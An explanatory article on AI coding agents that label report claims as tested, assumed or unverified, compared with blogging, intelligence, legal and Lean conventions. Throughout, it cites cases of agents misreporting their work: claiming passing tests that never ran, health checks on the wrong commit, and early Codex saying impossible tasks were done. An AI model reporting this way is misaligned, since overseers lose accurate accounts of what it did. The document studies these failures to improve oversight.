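# Agent reports that label claims as tested, assumed or unverified

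## What is a report that separates tested, assumed and unverified claims?

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a terminal, files or a browser. When it finishes, it usually writes a short message to the person who set the task, describing what it did and how things now stand. In a report that separates tested, assumed and unverified claims, the agent labels each statement in that message as tested if it ran a check, assumed if it took the statement for granted, or unverified if nobody has checked the result yet. Most of the research on such reports concerns coding agents, such as Claude Code or Cline, which edit and run software inside a developer's own project.

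### The agent, its work record and its report

Definitions of an agent differ on borderline cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as a system that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal, using tools and interacting with its environment. This definition excludes an AI that only auto-completes code.

A work record is the log of what an agent did and saw, including commands, outputs and file changes. The surrounding software, not the agent, writes this log as each action happens. A report is the agent's own account of its work, written for the person or program that set the task. A claim is one statement in a report that someone could check separately, so "the bug is fixed and all tests pass" contains two claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues,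 2026) uses nearly the same definitions to compare reports with work records.

Some claims are easier for a reader to trace than others. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, sorted 20,641 claims from the closing reports of real coding sessions. About 63% asserted an action, 32% an outcome, and the rest that the agent had left something alone. A reader can match "I edited the settings file" to an entry in the log, but to trace "The bug is fixed", they have to find an action that verified it. Labels are therefore most useful for claims about outcomes.

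The report matters even when the work record is available, partly because the record can be very long. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each user prompt led to around ten agent actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. A model that read the transcripts estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Someone who returns to a finished task therefore hasn't yet seen many of the choices made along the way, and may never see them.

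Developers do not seem to make up the difference by watching agents work. The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored an agent live. After the agent had finished, many skimmed its outputs and change summaries, and several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some checked more carefully, and one read and approved every line. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large company and they mostly delegated small tasks, so the interviews are a poor guide to how common each habit is. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers use Cline on a single task. Two looked away from the screen while the agent worked, and a third made the remark quoted in the title. Afterwards, none of the four could correctly state how many functions the finished script contained. The sample is too small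 to prove much, but the results are consistent with the interviews.

Giving people the full list of steps does not solve this either. In three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long traces of an agent's actions. Summaries of several steps at a time were shorter, but they could also hide the errors.

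So readers fall back on the report, which covers little of what the agent did. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent took a median of 59 actions and its report contained a median of four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. They point out that some omission is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log.

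*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a reader misses by seeing only an agent's reports. The researchers asked a language model 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. The model answered 92.7% correctly when it had the full work record and 52.0% when it had only the agent's accumulated reports. The agents themselves answered 93.6% correctly when asked directly. They could supply the missing information, but a reader of the reports would not have known to ask for it. In one task on Django, a web framework, the agent had noticed that with certain custom user models, a password change could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of a normal logout. Its progress reports did not convey this. The readers in this experiment were models, so the percentages do not transfer directly to human developers.

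### An invented example

Suppose a company copies data out of its main database every night. The job has become slow, and a developer asks an agent to make the export finish within ten minutes. The company, the job and the numbers are all invented. The agent rewrites a query, removes a column, and reports:

> Done, the export is now fast and all tests pass.

Here is the same work with labels:

For example, a report might label two claims as tested: 42 unit tests pass, and the export takes 6 minutes on a 10,000-row copy. It might label as assumed the claim that no other service reads the removed column, and label the running time on the 3 million production rows as unverified.

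The three words have exact meanings.

A claim is *tested* if the agent ran or observed a check during the task and the result bears on the claim. The 42 unit tests run small pieces of the code in isolation, so they bear on whether those pieces return the right values, but hardly at all on speed. Every check has a scope, meaning the object, version and conditions it covered. The timing check's scope is the current version of the rewritten export, run on a 10,000-row copy.

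*Assumed* marks a premise that the agent relied on without checking. The agent removed the column because it assumed nothing else needed it.

An *unverified* claim describes a result that the work is meant to achieve but nobody has checked. For example, the developer asked for a ten-minute export of the production data, and nobody has run one yet.

An "assumed" claim is a premise the work starts from, while an "unverified" claim is a result the work is supposed to produce. The line can blur. If the agent had written "removing the column broke nothing elsewhere", it would have stated a result, and the right label would be "unverified", although the underlying worry is the same. The distinction is still useful because the reader settles the two kinds of claim in different ways. Someone at the company may already know that the billing service reads that column, which an agent with access to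 only one code repository can't see. Nobody knows the running time, and the only way to find out is to run the job.

The labels "tested", "assumed" and "unverified" describe what a claim is based on, not how confident the agent is. An agent may be nearly certain that no other service reads a database column, but if it never checked, the claim is still assumed.

### What the labels let a reader decide

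With the one-line report, the developer can either accept the work or redo the checking from scratch. Every word of the report may be defensible, since the tests do pass and six minutes is fast.

The labelled report lets the developer estimate how long the export could take in production, which holds 300 times as many rows as the test copy. If the running time grew in proportion to the rows, six minutes would become 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours. The export might spend most of its six minutes on steps such as opening connections, which take the same time whatever the size of the data. But for the full job to finish in ten minutes, those steps would have to take up all but about 0.8 seconds of the six minutes. A developer who sees this will leave tonight's export in place and measure the new version's running time on a full-size copy, or run it beside the old one and keep the old output until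 the new job has finished.

The developer needs to decide separately what to do about the column. They can ask the teams that use the database, search those teams' code, or tell the agent to put the column back until someone answers. They don't need to rerun the 42 unit tests, so they can focus on the two open points and judge each part of the work on its own.

The label "tested" tells the reader little by itself. Without the row count, "Tested: the export takes 6 minutes" would mislead almost as badly as "fast". Xu and colleagues have related evidence from matters that a report had mentioned too vaguely to be useful. Mentioning each matter again produced no detectable gain in what a model could answer from the report. Adding the evidence itself raised the score by about 19 points over the mention alone, although the researchers chose that evidence knowing the correct answers. A labelled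 claim therefore needs to include the scope of its check.

Yang and colleagues describe a real case similar to the invented one. An agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, another coding agent, and checked it with a standalone start-up test. The test used a mock client in place of the real program and finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest a better wording, which keeps the 19 milliseconds, names the mock client, and adds that start-up in OpenCode still needs to be checked. With that wording, the agent still gets credit for the test and the user knows what to try next.

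### A checked claim can be false

A label describes how a claim was checked, not whether it is true. If the production export finishes in eight minutes tomorrow, "unverified" will still have been the right label today, because nobody had run the export yet. Likewise, the label on the claim that the column has no other readers would still be right even if the claim turned out to be true.

A claim is *supported* if the work record backs it. An *overclaim* is a claim that goes further than the work record supports, whether or not it is true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give an example in which an agent reported "All tests pass" although the session log contained no test run, only text searches through the test files. Even if the tests would have passed, the claim is an overclaim, and labelling it "tested" would be wrong. Yang and colleagues also note in their annotations that a gap in the support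 for a claim does not by itself establish that the claim is false. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of sampled reports, counting unsupported claims as well as false ones.

A claim can also have support without having been tested. In one session, an agent reported that the installation command `npm install` had generated a file. According to the session record, the file was absent beforehand and the command succeeded in that directory, but nobody looked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, while their automated detector flagged it. On a strict reading of the labels, the file's existence is unverified, though few developers would worry about it.

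The opposite case, in which a claim is tested but false, is more troubling. It can happen when a tool gives the agent a misleading result. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an experiment with 40 pairs of tool outputs. Both outputs in a pair reported the same result, but only one disclosed the tool's limits. In one case an agent searched an archive for documents from 1920, and the tool reported that it had found 20. The agent answered that the archive contained exactly 20. Such an answer can be wrong if the search tool stops at 20 results and its output omits that fact. The answer would still match everything the agent saw, so a reader who checked it against the work record alone would not notice the error. When the output disclosed the limits, agents overclaimed much less, except in cases about the provenance of information. Models assigned to verify the answers also reversed most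 of their verdicts once they saw the fuller output.

In the export example, the equivalent would be a timer that stops when the job enters a queue rather than when the file is complete. The agent would have tested the running time in good faith, but "6 minutes" would be false.

### Two open questions

A label is itself a claim, and an agent can get it wrong. The agent that wrote "All tests pass" after a text search could just as easily have written "Tested: all tests pass". *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) illustrates the problem with a function that approves an agent's work if the text contains the words "tests: pass". The function would approve the work whether or not those words summarise a real test run. The value of a labelled report therefore depends first on whether its labels match the checking in the work record.

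Accurate labels don't help a reader who skips them. The engineer who declined to read Cline's output might also skip three labelled lines, or see "Tested" at the top and stop there. Yang and colleagues present their rewritten reports as a design proposal and say the effect on readers' decisions has yet to be tested. There also appears to be no controlled trial of these exact three labels, so evidence on whether the labels match what was checked, and whether anyone uses them, has to come from similar cases.

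## Where does the habit of labelling claims by their basis come from?

People labelled claims by their basis long before anyone asked an agent to. Bloggers, intelligence analysts, lawyers and mathematicians all have conventions for this, and some languages mark a claim's basis in the verb. In several of these conventions, writers mix up how sure they are with what they checked, so readers struggle to tell which one a label means.

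### Epistemic status lines on blogs

An epistemic status is a line at the top of an essay in which the author tells readers how much weight to give it. *Epistemic State* (muflax, 2011), an early example, is a page explaining the markers used on the rest of the blogger's site. muflax wanted to keep old texts after a change of mind, but worried that readers would assume the author still endorsed them. The page itself is marked "believed", which shows the author's attitude but not the reasons for it.

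*About This Website*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, credits muflax with the idea of tagging essays by confidence and lists eight tags, from "certain" through "possible" to "impossible". Separate tags cover how complete a page is and how important its topic is. The confidence tag expresses how well-supported an essay is, or how likely its ideas are to be right. These can differ, because a hunch that nobody has looked into may be very likely, while a careful study may end at even odds. A reader who sees "likely" therefore cannot tell how much work went into the essay.

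Scott Alexander, one of the first well-known bloggers to use the "epistemic status" line, wrote it in free text. Others on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, copied him. Appleton's *Epistemic Disclosure* quotes several of Alexander's lines, in which he described one post as "total conjecture" and another as "pretty good" but not necessarily original.

Writers liked the line partly because it let them publish more. Rice, in *Belief*, finds it most useful for ideas that seem interesting but that the author isn't confident about. According to *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* (2018), Zuegel began using the line to share half-formed ideas and then received a lot of positive feedback from readers. This feedback is weak evidence of a benefit, since readers who skip the line have no reason to write in about it.

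Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status* proposed that LessWrong offer authors a few fixed options for a post's epistemic status, such as "exploratory" and "my best guess". A commenter called quanticle supported fixed options because authors had come to use free-text lines to show off their wit, and admitted to ignoring those lines most of the time. Another commenter objected that a fixed list loses nuance. In reply, quanticle said that the writer does lose something, but the reader benefits from being able to compare one post with another.

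An earlier proposal is much closer to the labels in an agent's report. *Epistemic Effort* (Raemon, 2016) suggested that authors state what they did to make sure they were right, instead of how confident they are. The examples range from "thought about it musingly" to a literature review and a randomised controlled trial. The first commenter thought that describing what you did would help keep you honest, because people interpret words such as "likely" as very different probabilities.

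Raemon also foresaw that an author could cheat by trying something on a couple of people and calling it a randomised trial. Another commenter in the *Epistemic Effort* thread pointed out that effort differs from testing, since someone can think hard about an idea without ever checking it against evidence. Both problems also apply to agents. The OpenCode plugin that hung in real use had passed only a token check, a start-up test against a mock client.

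Each of these lines covers a whole essay. In *Reasoning Transparency*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) instead asks authors to give their confidence in each major claim and the kind of support they have for it. That support might be, for example, careful examination of a study, shallow skimming of one, expert opinion the author can't easily assess, or a vague impression from reading. In one of Muehlhauser's examples, a wrist-worn sleep monitor "supposedly (I haven't checked)" agrees well with laboratory measurements. The phrase shows that the claim comes from somebody else's review and that the author did not check the original studies. An agent could write the same about a statement it found in a project's documentation.

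### Facts, assumptions and judgments in US intelligence

According to quanticle, Gwern's confidence words come from a list that US intelligence analysts use. Those analysts also have to label the basis of what they write. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment by the US agencies, gave a flawed account of Iraq's weapons programmes. Partly in response, Congress required in 2004 that evaluators check whether intelligence reports used sound methods. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and replaced it in 2015.

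ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current version of the directive, requires analysts to clearly distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument. A judgment is a conclusion drawn from the intelligence, the analysis and the assumptions. If a photograph shows forty trucks outside a warehouse, the presence of the trucks is intelligence. An analyst may assume that the trucks belong to the army, and would be making a judgment by concluding that the army is stockpiling supplies there.

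ODNI asks analysts to state the assumptions that an argument depends on or that fill an important gap in the information, rather than every assumption, and to explain how the judgment would be affected if one turned out to be wrong. That explanation would be useful in an agent's report too. In the export example, "assumed: no other service reads the removed column" is much easier to act on if the agent adds that any service that does read it will fail tonight.

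ODNI's companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to give readers enough information to judge the quality and scope of the sources, without listing every one.

Directive 203 has separate rules for confidence. Analysts express how likely an event is with a fixed scale of words, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). They may also give a confidence level, such as "high confidence", for how sound the basis of the assessment is, but they must not put it in the same sentence as the likelihood.

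In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden had no doubt that the site was part of a weapons programme, but he gave the assessment with "low confidence" because his analysts could not find the programme's other parts. The label described the evidence rather than his own belief. Bush decided against attacking the site because his policy required an imminent threat, and an assessment with so little evidence behind it could not justify a strike. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) retells the episode from Hayden's memoir.

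Friedman and Zeckhauser also ran a survey experiment with national security professionals recruited through the National War College. They split confidence into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information might shift the estimate. Each had its own effect on how participants evaluated high-stakes decisions. This is probably the best evidence from any of these fields that readers respond to information about the basis of a claim. But it comes from a survey, and it doesn't show that this information leads to better decisions.

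Confidence levels have caused problems in practice. A National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI released in 2024 but which uses information only up to April 2019, calls for serious thought about refining or replacing them, though it also includes the options of keeping them with better guidance or changing nothing. The 2007 directive did not define the levels, and agencies disagreed about the criteria. Senior readers were confused when a report gave a likelihood and a confidence level together, and the 2015 rule against combining them did not end the confusion. Most reports also seemed to default to "moderate", and a label that is nearly always the same gives the reader little information. An agent that marked every line "tested", or cautiously marked every line "unverified", would create the same problem.

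*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three untested premises of the directive, the first being that people can apply the standards consistently. Agent labels depend on a similar premise, that two people who read the same work record should agree on whether a claim counts as tested.

### Pleading "on information and belief"

US federal courts can penalize lawyers for factual claims that lack evidence and aren't labelled as such. Under Rule 11(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a complaint certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have evidentiary support. The lawyer can include a claim that doesn't have support yet only by specifically identifying it, and only if it is likely to gain support after further investigation or discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over documents and answer questions.

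Lawyers usually mark claims they believe but can't yet confirm with the phrase "on information and belief". Suppose a hospital machine burned a patient, and only the hospital has the maintenance log. The patient's lawyer can state the burn as fact, but write that, on information and belief, the hospital had not serviced the machine for two years. The lawyer still has to investigate before making the claim, and can't keep arguing it if the log later shows regular servicing.

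This is close to the label "unverified", except that the writer must also have grounds to expect that a later check will support the claim. A court can sanction the lawyer, the law firm or the client for breaking the rule, but an opponent who wants sanctions must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw the claim. The phrase probably helps the lawyer more than the judge. It protects the lawyer from a charge of having claimed evidence that didn't exist, but when a defendant asks to have a case dismissed early, the judge generally treats the facts in the complaint as true anyway.

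### Languages that mark the source in the verb

Speakers of some languages mark the source of a statement with a piece of grammar called an evidential. In Turkish, "Ahmet geldi" and "Ahmet gelmiş" both mean that Ahmet came. A speaker who saw him arrive uses the first, and one who heard about it or noticed his coat in the hall uses the second.

Tuyuca, a language of Colombia and Brazil, has verb endings that show the basis for a claim. *Evidentials in the Tuyuca Verb* (Barnes, 1984) describes five endings for a sentence such as "he played football". The choice depends on whether the speaker saw the game, heard it, found traces such as footprints, was told about it, or finds it reasonable to assume. The last ending is very close to the label "assumed".

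An evidential doesn't necessarily show how certain the speaker is. Someone can be sure of something they were told and doubtful about something they glimpsed at dusk. A blogger can leave out an epistemic status, but a Tuyuca speaker can't leave out the source, because the evidential ending is part of the verb. Evidentials show that people can mark the source of ordinary statements with hardly any effort, but not that this helps listeners make better decisions. A speaker can also still pick the wrong ending or lie.

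### Lean and the word "sorry"

The Lean proof assistant automates part of the labelling. A mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. To leave a step for later, the mathematician can write `sorry` in its place. Lean lets the work continue but warns that the proof is incomplete.

The gap stays visible further on. In this short example, the second theorem relies on the first, which has no proof:

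```lean
theorem helper (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := sorry
theorem result (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := helper n

#print axioms result
-- 'result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The second theorem does not contain the word `sorry`. The last command lists every axiom (a statement accepted without proof) that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. If `sorryAx` is in the list, a proof the theorem relies on is incomplete. Most ordinary mathematics in Lean depends on at most three standard axioms, so any other axiom in the list is worth checking.

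The axiom listing matters because an author can also fill a gap without writing `sorry`, by declaring the missing statement as a new axiom. In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten results on long-open problems, with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the "sorry" count was zero and took this to mean that every step was fully verified. A zero count can't establish that by itself, but the proofs are public, so anyone can run the axiom listing to check for added axioms.

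Lean also can't check whether the formal theorem means the same thing as the sentence in the paper, so someone has to read both. The model generated the mathematical arguments. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and they take responsibility for their correctness.

Without a formal proof, the reader has much more to check. When OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it noted that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Whether a manuscript has a Lean proof therefore works as a basis label for the whole paper, separating results that a program has checked from results that still need a specialist, though some of those may well be correct.

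### What the labels record, and who applies them

| Convention | What the label records | Who applies it | Who can catch a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic status | Mostly the author's confidence | The author | Readers, informally |
| Epistemic effort | Steps the author took | The author | Usually nobody |
| Directive 203 | Whether a statement is information, assumption or judgment | The analyst | Evaluators in the agencies and at ODNI |
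| "On information and belief" | Support that is missing but expected | The lawyer | The other side and the judge |
| Evidentials | How the speaker came to know | The speaker, because the grammar requires it | A listener who knows more |
| Lean | Missing proofs and accepted axioms | The author writes `sorry`, and a program traces what depends on it | Anyone who runs Lean |

The labels in these agent reports draw on several rows of the table. "Tested" describes the effort made to check a claim, "assumed" corresponds to the analyst's assumption or the mathematician's axiom, and "unverified" corresponds to the lawyer's marked claim or to `sorry`. In most agent reports today, the agent chooses the labels itself, as a blogger does, although a program could assign some of them.

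### What keeps a labeller honest

A blogger who writes "thought about it for five minutes" relies on memory, whereas an agent usually has its commands and their outputs in front of it. The agents that Xu and colleagues questioned could answer almost everything about their own tasks, so they had most of the information that accurate labels need. Having that information doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the agent that reported passing tests after a few text searches could also consult its own history. In long sessions, the surrounding software may replace earlier steps with a summary, and the agent then has to label its claims from that.

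An agent must also use the words of a label correctly. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, gave models controlled stories and found that their ability to produce expressions of certainty and possibility was limited and not robust. The stories tested general language about what is known or possible, whereas deciding whether a command was run is a narrower task and may be easier. The result is therefore a reason to check an agent's labels, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong.

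Reputation gives an agent less reason to label claims carefully than it gave muflax and Gwern. They wrote for returning readers, whose trust they could lose by using a marker carelessly. An agent often starts its next task with no memory of the last report, and it loses nothing if a developer stops believing it. The company behind the model has a reason to care because it can lose customers, but one wrong label noticed by one user is unlikely to change what the model writes for someone else an hour later.

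Penalties for an agent's mistakes fall on the people who use its work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 under Rule 11. OpenAI's staff similarly took responsibility for the ten proofs. A developer who merges an agent's code is also responsible for it, and so has a reason to check the agent's labels before relying on them.

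Honest labels also benefit human writers. A status line lets a blogger publish an unfinished idea without embarrassment, and "on information and belief" lets a lawyer file a claim before gathering all the evidence. An agent may have the opposite incentive, because the user asked for finished work and labelling part of it "unverified" means admitting that it isn't finished. If the people who rate a model's answers during training prefer reports that sound complete, the model will learn to leave such labels out.

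Agents have one advantage over bloggers and lawyers, which is that software logs what they do. If an agent writes "tested: 42 unit tests pass", a program can search the work record for the test run and count the results, much as Lean can check a proof for `sorry`. The comparison with Lean doesn't hold for assumptions. Lean can list every axiom because each step of a proof has to refer to something already stated. A work record contains commands and outputs, so if an agent never considered whether another service read the column, the record would not show that it had assumed none did.

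## What should the labels distinguish, and what do existing formats record?

The labels "tested", "assumed" and "unverified" don't identify a test run or specify what it covered. A program can find the run in the work record only if the claim identifies it, and a reader can rely on the result only if they know what the run covered.

In two cases that Yang and colleagues collected, agents ran real checks but claimed more than the results showed. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy". The health check result belonged to an older commit (a saved version of the code), because the old process was still running and the new build hadn't started. The other agent ran Biome, a tool that scans code for errors and formatting problems, and kept only one line of the output: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It reported "All clean", but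 Biome can print that line alongside errors, and a later check found a formatting error. Either agent could have labelled its claim "tested". Naming the commit that was checked would have exposed the first mistake, and showing the full output would have exposed the second.

### The fields of a labelled claim

Yang and colleagues propose that a claim that work is complete, or that something functions, should name four things: the artifact or revision it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it, and what remains unverified. Adding the statement itself and its basis label makes six fields. Here are two claims from the export example as full records, with invented details:

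| Field | Running time | Removed column |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The export takes 6 minutes on a 10,000-row copy | No other service reads the removed column |
| Object and version | The rewritten export, commit 4f2a | The `region_code` column, removed in commit 4f2a |
| Conditions checked | One run, with nothing else using the database | None, because the agent could see only this repository |
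| Basis | Tested | Assumed |
| Evidence | Output of the timing command, lines 1–14 | None |
| Still open | Running time on the 3 million production rows | Whether another team's service reads it. Any that does will fail tonight |

The statement about running time includes the row count, which could have gone under "conditions checked", because people copy single sentences from reports into tickets and messages. Someone who read only "the export takes 6 minutes" wouldn't know how many rows that applied to. The condition most likely to change the result therefore belongs in the statement.

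The evidence field should show or link to the output instead of describing it. If the agent in the Biome case had put "All clean" next to the one line of output it kept, a reader could have seen that the line showed that the run had finished but not that it was free of errors.

For an assumption, the evidence field is often empty, and the last field records what follows if the assumption is wrong, an explanation that ODNI asks for.

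The production running time appears under "still open", but it also needs its own line labeled "unverified", because the developer asked for a fast production export. A smaller question, such as whether the export slows down when the database is busy, can appear only under "still open".

### Hard cases

Most hard cases arise because a check covers only part of a statement. The usual answer is to narrow the statement to what the check covers and label the rest separately.

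Suppose the export uploads its file to a storage service, and the agent tests the upload against a mock, a small program that imitates the service. The claim "The upload succeeds against the mock" is tested, but "The upload succeeds against the real service" is unverified, because a mock behaves only as its author expects the service to behave. If the agent wrote the mock without a file size limit, it has also assumed that the real service has no limit that matters. *CodeScout* (2026) reprints the instructions for OpenHands, a coding agent, which forbid mocks in tests unless strictly necessary and require the agent to justify each use. The agent could record that justification in the conditions field.

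**When the agent wrote the test itself**, the label is "tested", and the conditions field should record who wrote the test. Such a test might pass whatever the agent had done. Suppose the agent's test requires the export to finish within ten minutes on the 10,000-row copy. The old, slow export might pass too, and then the result is no evidence that the rewrite helped. The system in *ADAPT* (2026) screens for this by running each new test on the code before and after a change, and requiring it to fail on the old version and pass on the new one. An agent can easily add "failed on the old version, passed on the new one" to the conditions field.

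Such a test can still check for the wrong thing. If the developer's ten minutes included the upload and the agent timed only the query, the test could fail before the rewrite and pass after it while the job was still too slow. In *ExecCritic* (2026), an agent that writes a test must also give reasons for what the test expects. It lists supporting evidence from the bug report, the documentation or existing tests; the plausible readings it rejected; and the details it deliberately left unchecked. The surrounding software checks that these lists are present, but their presence doesn't make the reasons good. Still, a developer who saw "the ten minutes include the upload" among the rejected readings could correct the mistake at once.

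**A test run before a later edit.** If the agent runs the 42 unit tests and then changes the query again, "the unit tests pass" is unverified for the final version, however small the change. The agent could accurately write "tested before the last change to the query", but if the tests are quick, it should run them again. If they take hours, the report should name the tested version and describe the later edit so that the reader can judge whether the edit matters.

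An agent may rely on a claim it read in documentation, such as a database manual's statement that removing a column takes almost no time. The agent has assumed this claim, and the evidence field should give the manual and its version. A guess gets the same label, so only the evidence field distinguishes the two.

Reading a file is enough to check a claim about its text. In another case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent raised a service's default number of results from 100 to 20,000 and assured the user that a refresh would now show every finding. The new default had no effect on the page, because the page's search code still asked for 100 results each time. An agent that reads the file can label the new default "tested", but the number of findings on the page was unverified.

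**Something the user said** is still assumed. If the developer tells the agent that nothing else reads the column, the agent should label that claim as assumed and cite the developer's message as evidence. The claim is worth repeating because a colleague might review the work, and the developer might have been guessing. The agent must also avoid adding to what the user said. One user supplied a piece of a web page's code without saying where it came from. The agent reported that it came from the onboarding model selector, but its markup matched a different component.

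A user can also paste in the output of a test run. The agent has then seen the result, so it can reasonably label the claim "tested" as long as it reports that the user ran the test and gives the version, if known.

If an agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, which replies that the integration tests pass, the first agent has only seen a report of the test run. It should label the claim "assumed", with the reply as evidence, until it opens the test output itself. The first agent also has to keep any caveats in the reply. In a case about an audio player with no sound, a delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The final report stated as fact that the component's output carried no audio, although no check had isolated the component as the cause.

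An agent pushed a fix to a branch (a separate line of work on the code) and reported that the fix was "already on that PR", meaning the pull request (a proposal to merge) from that branch. The agent had tested that the branch contained the fix and that the pull request existed, and it inferred its claim from those two facts. But the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the merged code didn't include it.

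Inferring one fact from others depends on a link between them. Here the link was that the pull request was still open, and nobody had checked that, so the conclusion was unverified. A good record would list the two facts as evidence and state the link under "still open". If the link is only arithmetic, the conclusion can keep the label "tested". For example, an agent that sees 30 tests pass in one file and 12 in another has tested that 42 pass.

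### Three published schemes

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. It sorts the claims in a report into six types, based on whether each claim needs outside evidence and where that evidence is. The right-hand column below applies these types to the export example.

| Type | Where the evidence is | Possible equivalent in the export report |
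|---|---|---|
| A | In a citation attached to the claim | "42 unit tests pass", with a link to the output |
| B | In a citation elsewhere in the same section | "None of them took more than a second", in the next sentence |
| C | In a citation in an earlier section | "The tests cover the new query", further down |
| D | Not needed, because the claim recaps the report | "In short, the query is new and the tests pass" |
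| E | Not needed, for example because the claim is common knowledge | "Ten minutes is 600 seconds" |
| F | Needed, but the claim has no traceable source | "No other service reads the column" |

Types B and C are the most useful part of the scheme for anyone who designs agent reports. In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, 37.5% of the claims that a reader could check against a source had no citation of their own. A program that treated every claim without a link as unsupported would get many of these wrong. Their system instead finds the earlier sentences that a claim depends on and uses their citations as candidate sources. A separate step then checks whether those sources support the claim.

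The types record where the evidence is, not what kind it is. A link to a manual and a link to a test result would both make a claim type A, so the scheme can't separate "assumed" from "tested". Type F claims have no source, so they skip the step that compares a claim with its source. In an agent's report, those are the claims a developer most needs to see.

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, starts from audit trails in organisations that run many agents. An evidence claim in this model has an event, a property, a mechanism, assumptions, a limitation and a threat scope. Brömme's worked example is a human's approval of an agent's action:

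- The event is the approval, and the property is that somebody recorded it.
- The mechanism is a signed record, a reference to its place in a sequence, and a digital fingerprint of the record lodged with an outside service.
- The assumptions include that the approver's signing key is valid and that the logging worked.
- The limitation is that none of this establishes that the approver had the authority to approve, or that the approval was wise.
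- The threat scope is later denial or alteration of the record.

For the 42 unit tests, the mechanism would be a log that the surrounding software writes. The assumptions would include that the agent can't edit the log and that the test program reports failures correctly. The limitation would be that the tests check small pieces of code and don't measure speed. The threat scope would include an agent that misreports the result but not a badly designed test, because the log would be accurate even if passing the test meant nothing.

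The assumptions field records what a result depends on, which the six fields don't. For example, "tested: 6 minutes" depends on the timer covering the whole job, which is false if the timer stopped when the job entered a queue. An agent rarely needs to state such an assumption for a familiar tool, but it should for a tool that it wrote itself or hasn't used before.

Brömme also offers a measure of whether a log is missing required events:

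C = M / N

N is the number of events that the rules require, and M is the number of those with a validated entry in the log. If a project requires five checks before a merge and the log shows four of them, C is 4/5, or 0.8. Brömme insists that N must come from a source other than the log. If N were counted from the log, it would leave out the missing check, and C would be 1. The "still open" field has the same weakness. An agent won't list a check it never thought of, but a program with the project's list of required checks can.

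Brömme proposes a conceptual model and leaves a set of support states, such as supported, partially supported and not supported, to future work. The model describes a piece of evidence in detail but has no short label that a developer could scan for.

The proposal by Yang and colleagues is the closest of the three to a labelled report, because it comes from real coding sessions and names the version and conditions. But it assumes that the agent ran a check. A premise the agent never checked, like the one about the removed column, has no conditions or supporting record, so the basis label has to be a field too.

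They also suggest that an agent correcting a claim should name the claim, keep the part that still has support, and state what remains to be done. One agent added four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the right total was 10. A good correction would change the total and keep the statement that it added four files.

### Codex: citations and blocked checks

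Early versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025). OpenAI responded in part by training the model to cite the files it changed and the terminal commands it ran.

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) includes the instructions for Codex's citations. Codex cites a file by its path and line numbers, and a command by the identifier of a block of terminal output and the line numbers within it. Each citation must be directly relevant to the text before it and may not point to empty lines. In pull requests, Codex cites files in the summary of its changes and terminal output in the section on testing.

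This is a precise version of the evidence field, but OpenAI's instructions put the citations in the final response and keep them out of the body of the pull request. The person who set the task can therefore click through to the test output, but not a colleague who sees only the pull request. The instructions also require Codex, after all code changes, to run every check listed in the project's AGENTS.md, a file of guidance for agents. That rule deals with tests that predate the last edit, and the file could supply Brömme's N.

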